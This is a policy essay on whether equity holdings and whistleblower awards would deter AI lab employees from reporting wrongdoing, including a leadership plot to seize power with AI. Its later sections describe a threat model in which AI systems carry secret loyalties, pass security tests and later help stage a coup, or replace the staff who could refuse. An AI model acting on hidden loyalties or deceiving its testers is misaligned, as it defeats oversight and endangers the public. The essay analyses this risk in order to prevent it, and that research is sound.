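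Of the 17 employees whom Dyck and colleagues could name, 14 (82%) said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. In Dey and colleagues' much larger sample, firms did not retaliate in 21% of cases and fired the whistleblower in more than a third. Yet the lasting loss of income was small, at $5,500 to $6,500 a year compared with similar colleagues at the same company. At that rate, $140,000 would cover more than 20 years of losses. But the researchers estimated each person's income from the median in their neighbourhood, so they could have missed a fall in pay for anyone who didn't move house.

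Exposure can also lower the value of an employee's shares. Dyck and colleagues found that share prices fell by about 20% in the two days around exposure. Their sample probably exaggerates the usual fall, because law firms tend to file shareholder suits after a price has dropped. A 20% fall would lose an employee with $700,000 in vested shares $140,000, which would cancel the expected award.

People who can't use an award programme have few other ways to be paid. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to bet against its shares until he realised that this broke insider-trading rules. He then offered his information to a short-seller, a newspaper, the government and a lawyer for shareholders, but all he got was a small consulting contract from the lawyer. Legal protection without payment may not achieve much. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protections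 Congress introduced in 2002, after Enron's collapse, affected employees, although their data end in 2004.

### Beri and Baker's proposal for AI

At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had a moral motive and 27% a financial one, but the sample includes only people who spoke out, and few of them could have claimed an award. Only Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, may have acted for money alone, and he didn't work for Madoff.

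Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office pay informants a percentage of the sanction, and suggest the SEC's 10 to 30% as a model. They would set a higher percentage for AI unless the sanctions are very large. They cite a model by the economist Yehonatan Givati in which the best award increases with the wrongdoer's gain from breaking the law and with what the informant personally loses by reporting. They expect both to be large in AI, partly because informants may be giving up lucrative careers. They would still keep the award below the sanction, because otherwise a company and an employee could break the law together, pay a $10 million fine, collect a $12 million award and split the remaining $2 million.

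### What lab staff can claim in late 2026

| Law | Status in November 2026 | Award for disclosure | Lost equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | None | Damages might cover it |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in Congress | None | Not named in the bill |
| US securities law | In force | 10–30% of penalties collected | Not named in the law |
| EU AI Act | In force, though some duties don't yet apply | None | Depends on national law |

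California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Staff who suffer retaliation can sue for damages, legal fees and an injunction. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls meagre for companies with over $500 million in revenue.

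The injunction may protect equity better than the damages do. Under the law as published on FindLaw, a court must grant appropriate relief once there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and an appeal doesn't suspend that relief. If a judge orders the company to keep the employee on, the shares would presumably keep vesting while the case continues. The company could still dismiss the employee for unrelated conduct.

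The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to give staff who handle serious safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally. This could spare some of them from having to choose between reporting a danger and keeping their jobs and unvested shares, since an employee whose identity stays secret keeps both.

However, SB 53 is poorly suited to a power grab. It protects reports of catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law, but only from employees whose job includes handling such risks. It also covers only three dangers: AI that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, this leaves out crimes that a person directs a model to commit, on any scale. Executives who used AI to seize power would be directing it themselves. An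 employee could rely instead on California's general rule, which protects reports of illegal conduct to the government or to someone in the company with authority to address it. That rule wouldn't cover reports to a newspaper, or reports of early steps that were still legal.

Congress may also replace parts of California's law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would put state safety laws for the most advanced AI under federal control, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

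The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and contractors nationwide. Six senators from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In late September 2026 its sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

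Under the bill, an employee who proved retaliation could get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages. The bill would also protect reports about legal conduct if the conduct posed a substantial and specific danger and the company had failed to respond appropriately. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to remove the condition about the company's response. They argue that an employer could cite even a cosmetic response to claim that the employee had no protection.

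**American securities law** is the only one of the four that pays whistleblowers, but the wrongdoing has to break securities rules. Reporting a company that lied to investors about a safety failure might qualify. A secret promise to a politician would probably count only if it made the company's statements to investors misleading. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Many of those awards will have come from earlier tips, so the ratio isn't the exact chance of an award, but an employee deciding whether to speak could hardly rely on getting one.

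The False Claims Act could pay some lab staff more than any law written for AI. Suppose a company sold a federal agency $100 million of AI services by lying about its security tests. The Act allows triple damages, so if a court treated the whole price as the government's loss, the company would owe $300 million and the whistleblower would get $45 million to $90 million of that. Courts may well put the loss lower, and an employee whose company had not defrauded the government would get nothing.

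The EU AI Act relies on the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive for its protections. Dey and colleagues note that the directive doesn't require member states to offer rewards. It does require compensation under national law, so courts in different countries could treat lost shares differently. An engineer employed in California would probably benefit very little from these protections.

### How far an award would go

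If California paid whistleblower awards, 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $300,000. The Anthropic employee in the earlier example, who has $20 million in equity, would lose about $7.7 million in unvested shares if dismissed. The table shows how likely a 30% award would have to be to offset that loss. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The turnovers in the table are illustrative.

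| Sanction | Award at 10% | Award at 30% | Chance of the 30% award needed to offset $7.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SB 53 violation, $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 | Not enough even if certain |
| Ten SB 53 violations, $10 million | $1 million | $3 million | Not enough even if certain |
| 3% of $5 billion, or $150 million | $15 million | $45 million | 17% |
| 3% of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion | $150 million | $450 million | 1.7% |

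Whistleblowers cannot receive an award from any of these sanctions. If they could, a share of a turnover-based fine could be worth more than most employees' equity, but a share of an SB 53 penalty could not. Beri and Baker's proposal would therefore do little for lab staff unless lawmakers also raised the penalties.

Even the larger awards would be worth less to an employee than they look. Regulators rarely have to impose the maximum fine, and 30% of a $15 million fine is only $4.5 million. An informant might also wait as long as the qui tam whistleblowers did. At a discount rate of 7% a year, an award due in ten years is worth about half as much today. Vesting dates are much closer and more certain, so an employee might reasonably value a dollar of unvested equity more than a dollar of possible award.

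The experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman fits this, since only a large reward made managers with restricted stock more willing to report than those who could sell their stock freely. Whether a reward is large depends on who receives it. Dey and colleagues' figure of $140,000 is about three years' pay for a typical employee of a listed American company. For Anthropic engineers, Gitau and colleagues cite median pay of about $557,000 a year, including equity, based on self-reported data. Three years of that pay would be about $1.7 million, still less than a quarter of the $7.7 million in unvested shares.

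### Protecting the equity itself

Governments could instead reduce the money employees lose by disclosing, most simply by compensating them for lost equity as well as lost salary. American law is unclear about whether employees can recover lost equity. Gitau and colleagues think the federal bill probably lets employees recover vested equity and might let them recover unvested equity too. Courts have sometimes awarded damages for lost stock options, but they have also called such losses speculative, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a court held that options aren't wages.

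How courts settle the question could change an award by millions of dollars. If an engineer earns $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, and is out of work for two years after being dismissed, double back pay on the cash alone comes to about $1.1 million. Including the equity at its value when granted raises this to $2.2 million. If the shares have risen tenfold since then and the court uses the current price, the total is about $12.3 million. Gitau and colleagues propose adding equity to the bill's definition of back pay, but they don't specify which price to use. For staff who joined before a steep rise in the share price, the choice of price could matter more than whether equity is included at all.

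Guaranteed vesting would prevent the loss from arising. The company would have to let a whistleblower's shares vest on their original dates even if it dismissed them. Take the earlier employee with $4 million in vested shares and $6 million in unvested ones, whose shares halve in price after an early disclosure. With the guarantee, the unvested shares would still be worth $3 million, and the stake cost of speaking, C, would change as follows, in millions of dollars:

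| Chance of unaided collapse (q) | C without the guarantee | C with guaranteed vesting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.20 | 3.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | −2.20 |
| 0.95 | −0.55 | −3.55 |

An award with a 30% chance of being paid would have to be $10 million to have the same effect on average. The guarantee doesn't stop the share price from falling, so speaking still costs this employee $3.2 million when collapse is unlikely. But if investors don't care about the wrongdoing, as with some neglected safety tests, the share price holds and the guarantee removes the whole cost.

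Gitau and colleagues suggest a more generous measure, accelerated vesting, which would give whistleblowers their unvested equity early. They compare its effect to that of an SEC award, but it would grow with the employee's stake instead of the company's fine, so it would pay most to the people with the most to lose. That also makes it easier to abuse. Someone who expected to be dismissed for poor work could file a weak report to keep their shares. Requiring a reasonable belief in the report, as the federal bill does, would rule out some of these claims but not all.

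Any such remedy depends on showing why the company dismissed someone. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume a dismissal within 90 days of a disclosure was retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise, but an employer could avoid this presumption by waiting until the 90 days had passed.

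Laws can also ban contracts that take vested equity from critics, as OpenAI's exit agreement threatened to do. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* reports that SB 53 already prohibits some restrictive agreements. The federal bill would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who made a protected disclosure. Gitau and colleagues argue that this comes too late for employees who believe the agreement is valid and never speak. They would also make it illegal to impose or threaten to enforce an agreement that discourages disclosure, as an SEC rule already does for reports to that agency. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have broken the law by sending its threatening paperwork, even if it never cancelled any equity. But the rule would cover only protected disclosures, and the federal bill doesn't protect statements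 to the press or public. Gitau and colleagues would protect those statements when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

A right to sell would matter most at private companies. It could guarantee whistleblowers a place in every tender offer on the same terms as their former colleagues, which would turn OpenAI's 2024 policy into a legal duty. It wouldn't let anyone sell before disclosing, because insider-trading law would still apply. It also wouldn't help if the disclosure scared buyers away and the company cancelled the offer.

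### Objections to paying for disclosure

Evidence from American fraud cases mostly contradicts critics' worry that awards encourage false or trivial claims. Dyck and colleagues found a smaller share of frivolous suits in healthcare than in other industries. Dey and colleagues found that when appeals courts improved the awards, the Justice Department investigated the average claim for 36.5% longer, joined more cases and saw more of them settle. If the extra suits had been mostly worthless, the department would probably have dismissed them quickly. Dey and colleagues also found no sign that employees had stopped reporting problems inside the company first.

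Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. If regulators regularly fined innocent companies, a company would expect a fine whatever it did and would have less reason to obey the law. An AI office would therefore need enough staff to check its tips. Checking them could be harder than in billing fraud, where investigators can compare an invoice with a patient's records. It might take months of technical work to test a claim that someone has subtly steered a model's advice to officials.

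The other common objection is that money crowds out moral motives, so that people who would have spoken from conscience hesitate once disclosure looks like a way to get rich. Beri and Baker cite a review by Wallmeier (2023) that found conflicting experimental evidence. They also cite interviews with pharmaceutical whistleblowers whose lawsuits could earn them 15 to 25% of the money recovered. These people named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, so the chance of an award hadn't visibly displaced their principles. But these interviews, too, leave out anyone whom the award deterred from suing.

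If crowding out does happen, a small award could be worse than none. An engineer with $10 million in shares wouldn't speak up for $300,000, but might dislike colleagues thinking they had done it for the money. Compensation for lost equity carries less of this risk, because it leaves the engineer no richer than if they had stayed silent.

Awards tied to the size of a fine also give employees a reason to wait. An employee who would receive 30% of the penalty might get much more by letting a violation grow before reporting it. Fear that a colleague will report first limits the delay, but that fear is weaker when fewer people know about the scheme. A regulator could pay more for early reports, or pay a fixed sum for evidence of a serious danger even when no fine follows. A fixed sum would also cover conduct that is dangerous but legal.

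## A share in seized power compared with a share in a fraud

Whistleblower awards and guaranteed vesting only help if a court can make the company pay. After a successful power grab, the leaders whom an employee had reported might control the courts. They could also decide what their supporters' shares were worth, so an employee who had stayed silent would have to trust them to share what they had taken. By contrast, an employee who stays silent about a fraud can hope to sell shares at an inflated price before the truth comes out.

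### Whose cooperation the leaders would need

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Coups have usually needed soldiers to carry out orders and officials to keep the government running, so these people could stop a coup if enough of them refused. The paper describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle.

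A head of state or military leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into the systems it supplies, such as military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup. Or senior people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use the systems' superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design to gain power until they could stage a coup.

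A lab's leaders would need help from some of their staff to carry out the second and third of these plans, as long as people still do most of the technical work. Someone would have to alter the training, get the altered system past the security team and account for the computing power. Many of these staff would see only part of the plan and might think it was a legitimate secret project. If AI systems did this work instead, fewer people would see any of the plan.

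A smaller group is also cheaper to reward. Two billion dollars would give 200 people $10 million each, or 20 people $100 million each. For a while, each of the 20 would also be harder to do without, and so could ask for more. They would lose this advantage once AI could do their jobs equally well.

### Sharing power and sharing the proceeds

The sociologist Philip Selznick made co-optation a standard term in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency that built dams and power stations. He defined it as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence. The newcomers may get real influence, or only a public role and a share of the blame.

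The Authority gave local farming interests real influence over its agricultural work, and they turned it away from some of its original aims. *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Hirsch, Baol and Lancaster, 2015) reports that fifty years later Selznick was still warning that co-optation could compromise too many of an organisation's goals.

Equity co-opts people by giving them a share of the proceeds but little say in decisions. The farm leaders Selznick studied, by contrast, could use their influence to protect what they had gained. Anthropic's staff can't outvote the founders, so they would have much less power to make the company's leaders keep a promise.

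### Why members of a small circle stay loyal

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) explains loyalty using the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest group of them whose support can keep the leader in power. In a democracy both groups are large, while a dictator may depend on a few generals.

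The number of supporters a leader needs affects how the leader spends money. Suppose a leader has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If the leader needs only ten supporters, he can instead give each of them $100, which they will prefer. With a hundred supporters, each would get only $10, so they would prefer the public good. Leaders who depend on few people therefore tend to pay those people privately and neglect everyone else.

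Supporters are more loyal when W is small relative to S. A challenger may promise a place to anyone who defects, but once in power the challenger can choose a different coalition from the whole selectorate. In the model, a defector's chance of keeping a place is W/S. If ten supporters receive $100 a year and the selectorate has 20 members, a defector can expect $50 a year under the new leader. If the selectorate has 1,000 members, the defector can expect only $1. The challenger has to make up the difference in advance, which is hard when the difference is nearly the whole $100 a year. The current leader can therefore pay supporters less and still keep them.

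A laboratory experiment in Bausch's *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* fits part of this. Leaders who needed only a small coalition rewarded particular individuals and built lasting loyalty, while people who supported the leader of a large coalition gained no later advantage from it.

The leaders of an AI company planning a power grab would need the support of only a small winning coalition (W), and could replace its members from a large pool that includes other staff, new recruits and eventually AI systems. Selectorate theory predicts that these insiders would stay loyal, and for smaller rewards than they might otherwise have demanded.

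But a whistleblower's position differs from that of a supporter who defects to a challenger. If an engineer exposes the plan in time, courts and elections carry on, and the engineer doesn't need a place in anyone's ruling circle to live safely or find another job. The fear of exclusion becomes strong only when an insider thinks the plan will probably succeed whatever they do. The engineer would also lose the public goods that a power grab destroys. In the theory, these include the rule of law and the protection of property, both of which shareholders need.

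### Promises that nobody can enforce

Supporters also have to judge whether the leader will reward them after winning. Svolik points out in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that no independent authority in a dictatorship can enforce an agreement between the dictator and his allies, and that violence is always an option for settling disputes. Magaloni adds in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that dictators who can't credibly promise not to abuse their loyal friends are in constant danger of being overthrown.

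Svolik collected data on 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, or 68%, and popular uprisings removed only 32. A place near the top often failed to keep people loyal, but we can't tell from these data how often it fails, because they leave out leaders who died in office or handed over power under the rules.

Sharing the gains more generously wouldn't always help. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) notes that a leader can't share some of the benefits of leading, so insiders may still want the top job for themselves.

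The threat of removal also makes a dictator keep promises. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) models a ruler who controls a share λ of all the power in a country and needs a share κ to govern. The ruler recruits allies who hold the missing amount, κ − λ, and promises them part of the benefits. If κ is 50% and the ruler controls 40%, the allies must supply 10%. If the ruler cheats them, they can only join a challenger, which works only if enough of them do it together.

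A ruler's allies may not know whether the ruler has cheated them, because the ruler can claim there was less to share than expected. Boix and Svolik argue that councils, parties and legislatures help, because allies who meet regularly under fixed rules can see more of what the ruler is doing. But these bodies restrain the ruler only while the allies could plausibly rebel.

If AI raises the ruler's own share of power from 40% to 45%, the allies need to supply only 5%, and at 50% the ruler needs no allies. Svolik uses the term "established autocrats" for rulers whose allies can no longer threaten them, and gives Stalin after the purges as an example. A lab's leaders might reach that position soon after seizing power, because the AI systems that replaced soldiers could also replace the engineers who helped.

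In a review of research on authoritarian power-sharing, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that real power-sharing requires a way to enforce the deal as well as a division of the spoils. Shareholders can normally enforce their claims by suing, but an employee who helps to destroy the independence of the courts also destroys the legal protection of their own shares.

### Syria and the Soviet Union

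A share in the spoils seems to have helped keep insiders loyal in Syria. According to Svolik, President Hafez al-Asad spent his last years assembling a coalition of old comrades-in-arms, business elites and officials of the ruling Baath Party to support his son Bashar. Bashar took over in 2000, and some of his allies became very rich. His cousin Rami Makhlouf, for example, controlled Syriatel, the country's largest mobile phone company.

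The regime's core held together when an uprising in 2011 turned into a civil war. Some prominent people defected, including the prime minister, Riad Hijab, but no insider removed Asad. Armed rebels overthrew him in December 2024. His allies had reasons besides money to stay. Many belonged to his religious minority, the Alawites, and feared revenge if the regime fell. The security services also made dissent dangerous.

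Makhlouf's loyalty didn't protect his fortune. In 2020, the government froze his assets in a dispute over money it said Syriatel owed, and a court put the company under a guardian. He complained in videos on Facebook, but he had no independent judge to appeal to.

Insiders were less loyal to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader whom Leonid Brezhnev and other colleagues removed in 1964. Several of the men who turned on him owed their careers to him. They had the privileges of high office, but Khrushchev had made those privileges insecure. He had required regular turnover in party posts and had weakened regional party officials by splitting their organisations in two. Brezhnev later dropped the turnover rules and let officials keep their jobs for many years.

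In both countries, what insiders expected to keep probably mattered more than what they had already received. Khrushchev's colleagues could act on their discontent because they controlled the party committees that could dismiss him and had the head of the secret police on their side. Makhlouf had money but no comparable way to remove Asad. AI staff who had helped their leaders take power would probably be closer to Makhlouf's position. In neither case did an insider expose a plot to the public beforehand, so the cases are better evidence about whether leaders keep promises than about who would become a whistleblower.

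### What a promised share is worth

Frauds tend to collapse because the money eventually runs out or someone checks. A blood-testing machine that doesn't work will fail when it is used on patients, and a company can't pay its debts with profits it made up. A power grab has no similar weakness once it succeeds, since its leaders could control the police, the courts and much of the press. An employee would therefore put q, the chance that the scheme collapses without their help, much lower for a power grab that seems likely to succeed than for a fraud. In the earlier example, lowering q from 80% to 20% raised the stake cost of speaking from $0.8 million to $6.2 million.

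H, the value of the stake if the scheme holds, could be much larger too, but the employee has to allow for broken promises. Suppose leaders promise an engineer $100 million and the engineer thinks they would keep the promise one time in ten. H is then $10 million on average. If F is 1, D is 2 and q is 0.2, as before, then:

C = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 − 2 = 6.2

The result is the same $6.2 million as for a guaranteed $10 million. The table shows how the result changes with the engineer's trust in the leaders, assuming the engineer gets nothing if they break their promise.

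| Chance that the leaders keep a $100 million promise | H, in $ million | C, in $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 38.2 |
| 10% | 10 | 6.2 |
| 2.25% | 2.25 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 | −1.0 |

A promise can therefore deter disclosure even if the engineer thinks the leaders will probably break it. Leaders can also promise $1 billion as easily as $100 million. But comparing these averages assumes that $100 million is ten times as good as $10 million, and few people value money that way. Someone who could already retire might prefer a safe $2 million to a one-in-ten chance of $100 million, especially if the other outcomes included prison.

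D, the value of the stake after disclosure, may also be higher than in a fraud, where the share price depends on the lie. An AI company's shares can be valuable because its products sell, and its leaders' plot adds nothing to that value until it succeeds. With the other numbers as above, C is 8.2 − D. Suppose an engineer has $10 million in vested shares, exposure removes the plotters, and the company carries on under new managers with its share price down 10%. D is then 9 and C is −0.8, so the engineer would be $800,000 better off speaking out, despite the $100 million promise.

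But if governments responded to the plot by closing the company or taking it over without compensation, D could be close to zero. The engineer can't know which would happen. Publicity about the size of staff holdings may make the engineer fear the worse outcome more, because a government that had narrowly avoided a coup might have little sympathy for millionaire employees.

### How many people have to stay silent

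Leaders need to worry less about the average insider than about the one who talks. If each of 20 people who know about a plan has an independent 5% chance of speaking, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.95 to the 20th power, or 36%, so the chance that at least one speaks is 64%. The table gives this chance for groups of different sizes.

| People who know | Each has a 5% chance of speaking | Each has a 1% chance of speaking |
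|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 87% |

To keep the risk of exposure below 10%, the leaders of a 20-person plot would have to get each person's chance of exposing it down to about 0.5%. With 200 people, it would have to be about 0.05%. Involving fewer people may be easier than making each one that reliable, which is one reason AI that replaces staff could matter more to a plot than any amount of equity.

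Co-opting most of the circle also does little to prevent exposure. Suppose equity reduces the chance of speaking to 1% for 18 of the 20 people, but the other two have objections that money doesn't affect, and each has a 30% chance of speaking. The chance that someone speaks is then 59%, only slightly better for the leaders than if all 20 had a 5% chance. Even if a company's average holding per employee were enormous, a recent recruit with nothing vested, or someone who has already decided to give the money away, might still expose the plot.

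These calculations assume that each person decides independently, which is doubtful. The leaders would avoid telling anyone likely to object. Colleagues also hear the same justifications and hold the same shares, so a change in the share price or the office mood affects them all at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the group is too frightened for anyone to speak, and otherwise each person has a 10% chance of speaking. Each person's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that somebody speaks falls from 64% to 44%.

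People may also wait for each other to act. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) asks why powerful insiders often fail to stop a dictator from taking more power at their expense. A plausible answer is that everyone benefits if someone resists, but the person who resists takes the risk. Similarly, each of 20 engineers might hope that another would call the regulator. A bigger circle would then be less likely to expose a plan than the table suggests.

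Each insider's expectations of the others also affect the stake cost of speaking. Suppose the plan collapses if and only if someone exposes it. With H at $10 million, F at 1 and D at 2, an insider who thinks each of the 19 others has a 5% chance of speaking puts q at 62%, which makes C $2.4 million. If the insider thinks each has only a 1% chance, q is 17% and C is $6.4 million.

Dependence can also make disclosure more likely. The first person to speak shows the others that the secret won't last, which raises q and makes it easier to speak second. A second witness also makes the first more believable. After OpenAI's staff revolt in 2023, an employee there might expect colleagues to act together but couldn't be sure which side they would take.

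### Status, mission and the fear of being left outside

Money is only part of the stake, and people have gone along with projects they doubted even when they had no equity. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because he feared that Germany would build one first. He left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled why colleagues who shared his concerns had stayed. They most often told him it was scientific curiosity. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He believed that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and left decisions about the bomb to others.

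Rotblat's account is one man's memory, 40 years later, of a lawful wartime project. He resigned without exposing the project and agreed not to tell colleagues his real reason. But his account shows that interesting work, a cause and a career can keep capable people on a project even when they have no shares in it.

Status may be especially valuable to people who are already rich. An engineer with $20 million has little use for another $5 million, but may care a lot about being one of the few people whose work shapes the technology. That position would be worth more if the company came to dominate a country. But it would then depend entirely on the leaders' goodwill, and AI systems could take over the work that made it interesting. Social pressure was a common deterrent in Beri and Baker's cases, but their sample can't show how much wealth a lab employee would give up to keep colleagues' respect.

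**Belief in the mission** counts as part of the stake in both political models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include an "affinity" for the leader, which can be anything from friendship to shared ideology. Leaders prefer supporters with a high affinity because they are harder for a rival to win over. In Boix and Svolik's model, allies may also value favourable policies for ideological reasons. A lab leader planning a power grab would have good reason to recruit believers, who might value AI in the right hands more than any payment. Believers would also be more likely to trust the leader's promises.

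There is little direct evidence about AI staff. A former Anthropic employee said that many colleagues think it responsible for the company to gain power, but the remark concerned legal commercial power. Staff who believe in the mission might be the first to object if they thought the leaders had betrayed it. Kokotajlo's break with OpenAI may be an example.

An employee's dislike of the outcome can be put on the same scale as the money. In the example with a C of $6.2 million, suppose the engineer would give up $7.75 million to avoid living under an illegitimate government. Taking that from H reduces it to 2.25, and C falls to zero. Many people might put the figure far higher, since their families would live under the same government. (Anyone who includes this in H should leave it out of B, the benefit of a successful report, or it counts twice.)

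Unlike a promised reward, **fear of being left outside** doesn't require the leaders to be generous. The engineer only has to think that outsiders will fare worse than insiders. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the fear of losing their place keeps supporters loyal even when the leader pays them less. Toner's account of OpenAI employees who were too afraid of Altman to oppose his return is weak evidence of something similar, though they faced an awkward relationship with a chief executive, while someone who had tried and failed to stop a dictator could face prison.

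This fear therefore depends heavily on how likely the power grab seems to work. If it looks likely to fail, the participants are the ones in danger, because investigators will want to know who took part. Someone who would have spoken up in March might stay silent in June because the plan had made progress, even if their shares and values hadn't changed.

### Whether dominance binds staff more than fraud did

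A share in seized power could give staff a stronger reason to stay silent than a share in a fraud, because it could keep its value. Enron's insiders had to sell before the collapse, but people who expected a power grab to succeed would have no such deadline. Their reward could include safety and position as well as money. If they tried to expose the plan and failed, the state could punish them, whereas a company can only dismiss or sue them. They could also tell themselves that they were serving humanity, which is harder to believe when falsifying accounts.

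A fraud pays its insiders in money they can spend elsewhere, under laws that still protect their property. An Enron executive who had sold shares could keep the proceeds without Lay's permission, at least until he was prosecuted. After a power grab, the rulers could take back whatever they had given their insiders, as happened with Makhlouf's fortune. Staff who hold millions in lawful equity have also done very well under the existing order, and would be trusting their wealth to leaders who had just broken far more important promises. Seizing a government is also more obviously wrong than treating an expense as an asset, once people recognise that it is happening.

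The case for weaker loyalty seems more convincing for ordinary staff. Their shares are valuable mainly because the company sells useful products in a country with working courts, and rulers who didn't need these staff would give them no special protection. The money should deter them from speaking out mostly because they could be dismissed before their shares vest, or because a disclosure could destroy the company. This assumes that they think ahead about what a power grab would do to their property. Many may instead see only a rising share price and assume that the law will keep protecting their shares.

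The argument that a share in seized power would create stronger loyalty than a share in a fraud is more convincing for the few people close to the leaders, who would know the most and could expect the most. They might have personal promises, a role in the new government, and good reason to fear both a failed plot and a successful one they had opposed. But even they would have to wonder how long the leaders would need them, because they could best hold the leaders to their promises before the seizure, when a single disclosure could still stop it.

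Insiders are safest speaking early in the plan, while courts still work and the leaders can't do more than dismiss them. But the evidence is also weakest then, because the plan may consist of little more than an unexplained training run and a few private meetings. By the time the evidence is clear, they might have concluded that the leaders are going to win.
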